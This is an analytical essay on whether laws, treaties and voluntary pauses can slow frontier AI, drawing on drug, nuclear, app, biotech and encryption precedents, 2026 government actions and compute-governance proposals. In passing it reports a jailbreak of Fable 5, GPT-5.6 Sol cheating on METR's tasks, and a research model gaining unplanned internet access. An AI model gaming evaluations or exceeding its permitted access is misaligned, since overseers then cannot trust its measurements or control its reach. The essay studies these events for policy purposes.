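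The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Grabowski and his coauthors found that most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline, as did new drugs' share of sales. But the law had benefits that a count of new drugs doesn't measure. It laid the groundwork for today's system of phased clinical trials, as Greene and Podolsky (2012) point out. And although the law slowed the arrival of new drugs, companies kept increasing their research budgets through the 1960s.

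### Nuclear power after 1971

In July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed US reactors, had to write its own environmental impact statement for each plant. The case concerned a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months while the commission changed its procedures.

*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) found that construction permits issued before the ruling had taken an average of 14 months to review. Applications already pending when the court ruled took 40 months, and later ones took 33. Reviews had been getting longer since the late 1960s, so the ruling did not cause all of the increase.

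Costs rose even more. Plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, while those begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). The rules grew stricter and kept changing during construction, so crews sometimes had to remove finished work, and a change to one system disrupted others. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a finding that reactors under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

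None of these comparisons has a control group as good as Britain was for drugs. The Institute for Progress cites a study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues that attributed at least 30% of the increase in nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1988 to regulation. MIT News reports that the same researchers considered safety rules only one of many causes. The Atomic Energy Commission observed in its review of 1973 that construction costs were rising rapidly for all kinds of power plant. It blamed the increase in nuclear costs on regulatory changes and licensing delays, but also on inflation, late equipment and a shortage of skilled workers (quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*).

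By the 1980s, electricity companies also faced high interest rates and lower forecasts of demand, and they abandoned many unfinished reactors. Faster licensing did not rescue the industry. The commission reported in 1974 that it had cut permit reviews to 19 months, but the demand that companies had expected never returned, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) later described nuclear power as an option that no electricity company would seriously consider. Regulation clearly made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, but with demand so weak, many companies probably would have stopped ordering them even under the old rules.

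The slowdown took a long time to affect the amount of electricity produced. A chart that the think tank AEI published with Pielke's article shows US nuclear generation more than doubling by 1990, as plants approved before 1977 came into service. No new US reactor started up between 1996 and 2016. The American slowdown did not end the technology elsewhere, and China's nuclear output grew by almost 800% in two decades, from a very low base. The United States is now trying to reverse the slowdown. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) describes a burst of legal changes meant to speed up new reactors, including a requirement that the regulator be "efficient".

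Longer reviews may have made the plants safer. Benson found that a reactor whose operating licence took 1% longer reported about 0.4% fewer low-level safety incidents, after allowing for its age, technology and other circumstances. Benson does not claim to have proved that longer reviews caused the difference, and minor incidents may be a poor guide to the risk of a meltdown. The finding still matters for AI, because slowing development is worth the drawbacks only if the delay improves safety.

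### Mobile apps after 2018

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gave people more control over their personal data and applied to app developers anywhere in the world who handled Europeans' data. The law worked mainly by raising costs and threatening fines, since no official had to approve an app before its release.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or about 32%, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. New apps appeared 47% less often after GDPR took effect. The economists found apps by following Google's suggestions of similar ones, so they often discovered an app months after its launch. To avoid mistaking this delay for a decline, they compared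 only apps found within the same length of time after launch.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had been removing apps from its store. Google began its first large purge of outdated and non-compliant apps at about the same time, and the number of apps in the store started to fall in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. On one day it dropped by more than 116,000. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, had no comparable drop. This seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps.

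The decline in new apps is harder to dismiss, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches fell by about half in Apple's store as well. But launches had already started falling in 2017. Developers may have been preparing for the law, as the economists believe, or the market may have been filling up. The law affected developers worldwide, so there is no good control group. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law evidently deterred some apps, though probably fewer than the headline figures suggest.

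The app case is also a poor guide to how compliance costs would affect a frontier developer. An extra legal bill that could easily shut down an app earning almost nothing would hardly affect a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power.

### Gene splicing and encryption

In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. No law required anyone to stop. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the risk, but still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants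 in 1976.

The broad moratorium lasted about seven months, and scientists appear to have largely respected it. Its long-run effect on progress was probably small. By 1978, researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and the FDA approved the product in 1982. Nobody can say with much confidence how much sooner these advances would have come without the moratorium, because Berg's group asked every laboratory to stop at once, leaving none for comparison. Homeland Security Newswire credits Asilomar with doing much to keep research from getting ahead of safety. But the biotechnology industry hardly existed in 1974, and the same article notes that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals may.

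The US government had much less success with encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. For much of the 1990s, the only encryption products American companies could easily sell to foreigners were weakened ones, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997, a graduate student named Ian Goldberg found such a key in three and a half hours by trying the possibilities on a network of computers.

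US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after he released it in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code in books, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned the pages back into computers. Foreign companies also made their own encryption products. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of the restrictions.

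The evidence for this failure comes from the history of events, not from a measurement of the controls' effect. The controls may well have delayed everyday use of strong encryption, since many people abroad used the weakened American products for years. But they were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it badly, and those people were the most willing to look for it elsewhere.

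### Does frontier AI have the features that made slowing possible?

The cases suggest four features that make a technology easier to slow. In the table, "weak rival demand" means that few customers, companies or countries are eager to go ahead when others hold back.

| | Few producers | Visible facilities | Gate before market | Weak rival demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Yes | Yes | Government licences | Yes, after the early 1970s |
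| New drugs | Fairly few | Partly, through human trials | FDA approval | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fairly few laboratories | Partly | Grant conditions from 1976 | Yes, commercially |
| Mobile apps | No | No | App stores' own rules | No |
| Encryption | No | No | Export licences only | No |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Data centres, but not research ideas | No general licence | No |

Five hand-picked cases can't show how much each feature matters, especially as the features tend to occur together. The drug case is the most informative because the rules had a large effect even though demand for medicine was strong. Weak demand therefore isn't necessary for regulation to slow a technology, at least when a government can keep unapproved products off a valuable market.

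Fewer companies train frontier AI models than the 15 that accounted for 80% of American drug research in a survey cited by Grabowski and his coauthors. The US reactor business was also concentrated, with four dominant manufacturers. This advantage for regulators may not last. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as in Carlsmith's estimate, that requirement would fall by almost four-fifths during a standstill as long as the one after Calvert Cliffs.

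A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but a forbidden training run may look much like permitted work on the same chips from outside. A reactor's purpose, by contrast, is obvious from its design, and a drug trial needs patients and doctors. Research into better training methods needs neither a distinctive building nor volunteers, and in that respect it is more like encryption.

The United States has no general requirement that developers get a license before training a frontier model. Congress could create one, but the stage at which a license is required matters more for AI than it did for drugs. A drug company earns nothing from a medicine it can't sell, while an AI developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A rule that covered only sales might therefore slow AI development very little. The FDA's power to stop human trials is a better precedent than its power to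 block sales, because it applies during development.

Frontier AI most clearly fails the condition that rivals have little demand for the technology, because companies and governments are already racing to develop it. Even the successful drug rules pushed some activity abroad. After 1962, American companies introduced a growing share of their discoveries in Britain before, or instead of, the United States. This had little effect on the safety of American patients, because the FDA still protected them. A US regulator could not protect Americans in the same way from a dangerous AI system built abroad, and leaked weights would spread as easily as PGP did. Export controls on encryption came too late for software that was already on foreign computers, but a limit on training would apply before there were any weights to copy.

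## Has any rule, order or pause slowed frontier AI so far?

Governments have delayed the release of frontier models and restricted China's access to advanced chips, but no government appears to have stopped a frontier training run. Only developers themselves are known to have halted frontier training, and those halts have lasted weeks.

| Case | Who acted, and on what authority | How long | What it delayed |
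|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | US Commerce Department, under export law | Since October 2022 | Chinese developers' access to computing power |
| European privacy cases | National regulators, under data protection law | Weeks to months, 2023–25 | Europeans' access to finished products |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, by choice | From April 2026 | General release |
| June executive order | President Trump; developers may decline to take part | Up to 30 days per model | Nothing by itself |
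| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, under export law | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Access for all customers and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | From late June 2026 | General release |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI, by choice | Two weeks | Some reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI, by choice | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models |
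| Anthropic's next generation | Anthropic, by choice | At least six weeks from November 2026 | Pretraining |

### The June order and the recall of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The signed order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

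The order sets no rules on when training may begin or how fast it may go. Even a developer that took part might lose little time, because officials could examine a model while the company finished its own tests. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. But the government kept its existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

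Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models, and Amodei refused. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national.

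The US government could order Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials had previously aimed such controls mainly at chips and other hardware, according to The Indian Express's *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why*.

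Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It said the jailbreak was narrow, had turned up only minor and already known software flaws, and gave users only what they could get from other public models. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. The company had a commercial interest in this argument, but the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could weigh against it. White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts told reporters that this might be impossible.

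The two sides settled within three weeks. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories, which Fortune (2026) describes as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department dropped the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider.

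Near the end of June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of vetted American organisations. OpenAI had not planned any restriction but agreed. The request had no stated legal force, but the government had just taken a competitor's best products off the market, so refusing would have been risky. Lau and colleagues report that Dean Ball, a former White House official who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the conditions for approval kept shifting and that not even the administration knew what they were.

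Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, also criticises the system as weak, describing federal testing as secret, voluntary and not rigorous enough. The paper puts the testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, against $2.1 billion for the FDA's oversight of drugs. This criticism is compatible with Ball's, because officials can act drastically against one model without having the staff to examine them all.

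Developers can also hold back a release without a government order. In April, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and gave it only to selected organisations, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The public got a model of comparable ability about two months later, when Fable 5 appeared. This delay was several times longer than the June recall.

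### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's two pauses affected training itself. On 18 August the company announced it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and says its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

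These pauses are better examples of slowing development than anything Washington did in June, and the second led to a specific safety improvement. But together they lasted less than four weeks, the first covered only part of OpenAI's training, and the company chose the terms. They also didn't bind Anthropic or Google, which could keep training throughout.

### Chip controls and China's lag

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though it has changed the limits several times. These controls affect training because a developer with fewer good chips can run fewer large experiments. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

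Chinese models still trail the American frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. It is uncertain how much of the lag the controls caused. American companies also had more money and an earlier start, so Chinese developers might have trailed anyway. But smuggled chips have weakened the controls, and Kornbluh writes that Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. Without the smuggling and copying, the lag would probably be longer.

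The controls did not slow the frontier, whatever they did to Chinese developers, because American companies set it. They matter to a slowdown indirectly, through any effect on the American lead. With a seven-month lead, American developers could lose about seven months to a slowdown before Chinese developers caught up, if the Chinese kept their present pace and did not depend on copying new American models. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer.

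### Late releases in Europe

European regulators have delayed several AI products, mostly on privacy grounds. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU that July, almost four months after its launch in Britain and the United States. Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant in 2024 at the Irish regulator's request and released it there the following March. Meta also withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

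Europeans waited for all of these products, but developers elsewhere could train their next models in the meantime. Such delays would have much effect on the frontier only if the EU made up much more of a company's revenue, or if it regulated training as well as sales. European officials have also had to wait because of Anthropic's own caution. The restricted Mythos model appeared in April, but the European Commission confirmed an agreement on access only on 1 June 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

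### Measuring the pace

To tell whether any of this slowed progress, researchers need a measure of progress. The best known comes from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, which uses the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take.
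2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. This length is the agent's time horizon.

Such a curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success becomes less likely on longer tasks. When t equals h, p is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messy ones.

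In January METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023. At the faster rate it grows nearly sevenfold in a year. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several measures, coinciding with the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its evidence comes largely from programming and mathematics, and it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

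The test can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. In May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR could not give a dependable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's new model, because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

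METR has also measured the pace from inside a developer. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the company's progress in one year would have taken roughly two. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI's help with research.

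The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders can't easily resolve this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that publishing what drives the speedup could give others a road map for going faster, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group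 says*.

### Whether any of the delays appears in the trend

None of the 2026 delays is visible in these figures. The measured pace rose in the year when governments and companies intervened most. The interventions may still have had an effect, because progress might have been even faster without them.

The delays were also too short for these measures to detect. If all progress had stopped for 18 days, about as long as the June recall, a doubling time of 131 days implies that the time horizon would afterwards be about 9% lower than it would otherwise have been. An 11-day stop, the length of OpenAI's September pause, would lower it by about 6%. Both effects are tiny compared with the spread in METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ by a factor of more than 20. On Anthropic's index, an 18-day stop would reduce a year's progress from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.8, well within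 the margin of error. These calculations assume that every company stopped. When only one pauses, progress at the frontier may not slow at all, because another company's model can take the lead.

A delayed release can also make progress look slower than it is. METR's time-horizon chart covers public models, so a model that a developer holds back appears late or not at all, even if the developer's staff use it every day. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could think progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump at Mythos. That view no longer holds once the unreleased models are included. Anyone who judged a ban on releases by the public trend might therefore conclude that the ban had slowed development when it had only hidden the progress.

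Anthropic's own training record is the most direct evidence on whether the June recall slowed development. The company finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. The recall ended on 30 June, so the first model was probably in training, or close to it, while customers had no access to Fable 5. The third model's training ended after Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

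A much longer ban on sales could slow a developer by cutting the revenue that pays for its chips, but over 18 days this effect must have been small. A company might even use the idle chips for research. The clause in the June directive that barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models was the most likely to have slowed development, because it took research tools away from people building the models' successors. Officials wrote that clause to protect national security rather than to slow development, but it shows that a government order can restrict a developer's internal use of its models as well as its sales. The Commerce Department took less than a day to cut off a model from customers around the world, but to slow development it would have to restrict training or internal use at every leading developer for a sustained period.

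## How could a government enforce a limit on AI training?

To limit AI training, a government would have to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners are doing with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty for this purpose, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers what could make this regime unworkable before governments decide they want it. Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, if necessary for decades, and Peter Barnett helped write both. Their claims that the scheme would work therefore deserve some suspicion, but their accounts of how it could fail are easier to trust because they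 count against the institute's own proposal.

### From a threshold to an inspection

The draft treaty would work roughly as follows:

1. **Set thresholds.** Governments ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval in advance, and smaller ones need none.
2. **Track new chips.** Inspectors follow AI chips from the factory to the data centre that installs them.
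3. **Gather existing chips.** Within 120 days, each country puts every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that it has declared, and submits a register of the chips.
4. **Check what the chips run.** Inspectors use cameras, power measurements and the operators' records to tell whether a facility is training a model or only running one. They can rerun some of the declared work to confirm the records.
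5. **Restrict research.** Governments prohibit work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
6. **Inspect suspicious sites.** A country has to admit foreign inspectors within 24 hours of the coalition's decision to send them.
7. **Punish violations.** Each country penalises its own companies and researchers. The coalition can call for sanctions against a state, and as a last resort its members may disable the hardware by cyberattack or military force.

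The limit applies to compute because officials can estimate how much a training run will use before it begins. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Advocates of a limit disagree about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a threshold for an outright ban, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The treaty's figure of 10^24 is the strictest, a hundredth of the 10^26 in US state laws and less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024.

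Tracking new chips is probably the easiest step, because few companies are involved in making them. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and that two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory they use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear technology, where each of the goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

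Finding chips that companies have already bought is harder. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to spot because of its size and electricity use, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers. The treaty sets its limit at 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because few individuals own that many and a cluster that small is slow. It would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

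Checking how owners use AI chips depends on technology that is not ready. Training requires chips to exchange much more data with one another than running a finished model does, so inspectors could look for that traffic. But Scher and colleagues think chips that can reliably report their own use are two to five years away. Until then, they would station inspectors in data centres and require owners to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors could not determine. The US nuclear regulator already uses on-site inspectors, keeping two at each commercial power plant.

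Other states have to be able to confirm all this, since neither the United States nor China would take the other's word for it. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other's inspectors despite deep distrust. That precedent suggests that rivals can agree to inspections, but inspecting AI would be technically harder because inspectors would have to distinguish two uses of the same chip, whereas START inspectors could count missiles. The draft also weakens verification by requiring every member of the governing council to consent to a surprise inspection. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on the threat of sanctions or force.

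A single country could adopt much of this without a treaty. Belfield describes a milder domestic version in which developers first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before they start. Auditors would check data centres' usage, and a company that refused oversight could not buy chips in large numbers. Later, an international agency could certify each country's rules, and countries without certification could not import the best chips. The drawback of acting alone is that rivals may not stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

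### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

The United States already tries to control where advanced chips go, and its record suggests how hard it would be to track them. Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, was a major customer of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

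The allegations remain unproven, and the department maintains that it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. But even if the department did nothing wrong, about a year passed between the handover to the Justice Department and the listing. A shipment of 10,000 H100s is enough to complete a frontier training run in about four months, so if an enforcement agency took a year to act on a missing one, the forbidden model could already exist.

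A limit on AI training could fail even if most of the world's AI chips were in well-monitored data centres, because the untracked chips might still be numerous enough for one large training run. Scher and colleagues raise this objection to plans that would monitor only new chips. Chips sold legally could add to the untracked supply if the buyer's country later refused to admit inspectors. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the chip concerned, the H200.

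The US government has begun to close some of the gaps. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Barnett wants governments to go further and require that new chips work only if their location is verified. Governments would still have to find older chips, which this requirement would not cover.

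### How quickly a fixed threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today could be matched with *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates to a model that now needs 10^26 operations, the threshold in US state laws.

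| Years from now | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

After three years at the slower rate, a developer could train the model with about a twenty-seventh of the original compute. A cluster of 16 H100s would still need more than seven years, so only an organisation with many chips could train it. A regulator could keep up by periodically lowering the threshold. At the faster rate, the same 16 chips would need about eight hours, and no government could enforce a limit on such short training runs by counting operations.

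The slower rate is close to the one Carlsmith uses, a halving every eight months, or 2.8 times a year. The faster rate is the top of a wide range, and it would have to persist for three years to produce the last figure in the table. Progress may also be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold. A regulator who had planned for steady progress would have little warning of another invention like it.

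Somebody therefore has to keep lowering the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do so whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, but the governing council would have to agree to keep the change for longer. Thresholds for reporting duties usually move in the opposite direction. Belfield expects them to rise over time so that they cover only the few largest systems, which is sensible if the aim is to monitor the most advanced models. If a compute threshold meant to limit capability rose in the same way, developers would gain from both larger permitted training runs and better methods.

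Lowering the threshold extends the limit from a handful of companies to universities and eventually hobbyists. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview, although about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. They admit that they dislike the idea of restricting research, which also raises a constitutional question that US courts have never settled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law on nuclear secrets violated freedom of speech.

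### Models that already exist

A limit on training works best before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett explains that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. To stop people from running a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters everywhere and judge what each one was doing, since someone might be using the same model to answer a student's question or to design a weapon.

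Deleting the model would not reassure anybody either, because a developer that destroyed every copy could still be unable to prove it to a rival government. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers routinely make many copies during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Once a company publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, a government can no longer set a limit below that model's abilities. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the treaty's threshold, and developers had released many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, and would ban only further training above 10^23 operations, which could make an old model considerably more capable. Under their plan, everyone would still have at least the best model released before the limit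 took effect, and each year of delay would raise that minimum.

Barnett argues that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, so the regime would let people keep running them. But Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help build a dangerous successor, and the AI-driven speedup that METR measured at Anthropic now casts doubt on that argument. If a government capped training runs today but left internal use alone, developers could still use AI models as tireless researchers to look for training methods that need less compute, and the cap would lose its effect sooner. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement addresses part of this problem. Inspectors could enforce it more easily than a worldwide rule on running models because it concerns a few companies whose staff and computers they could see, but it would not cover copies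 of models elsewhere.

### What accumulates during a pause

Opponents of a pause often object that chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas, so capabilities would jump when the pause ended or someone broke it. People in the field call this an overhang.

Suppose a pause on large training runs lasts two years, while the stock of chips doubles each year (an invented figure) and training becomes three times more efficient each year. When the pause ends, developers have four times as many chips and methods nine times as efficient, so their largest run could have 36 times as much effective compute as before. Without a pause, they would have made the same progress in several steps and could have studied each model before building the next. A single jump gives developers and everyone else less chance to notice that something is going wrong.

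The example also shows the limits of the objection, because the models that follow the jump are no more capable than those developers would have had by then anyway. They would probably be less capable, since companies that cannot sell better models have less money for chips, and researchers who cannot do large runs learn less about what works at scale. A pause therefore gains time but makes progress less gradual. That is a poor tradeoff if safety researchers can learn only from stronger models, but a better one if they already have plenty to study in current models, as Amodei now argues.

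Governments could also limit how many chips and research advances accumulate. The draft treaty lets the governing council cap yearly production of AI chips at a level that replaces old ones and allows modest growth, expressly to prevent a stockpile. In the example, an effective freeze on the stock of chips would cut the jump from 36-fold to 9-fold, an effective restriction on research would cut it to 4-fold, and both together would nearly eliminate it. Regulators could spread out any remaining jump by raising the threshold in stages. If they tripled it every six months, developers would need about 20 months to use up a 36-fold backlog.

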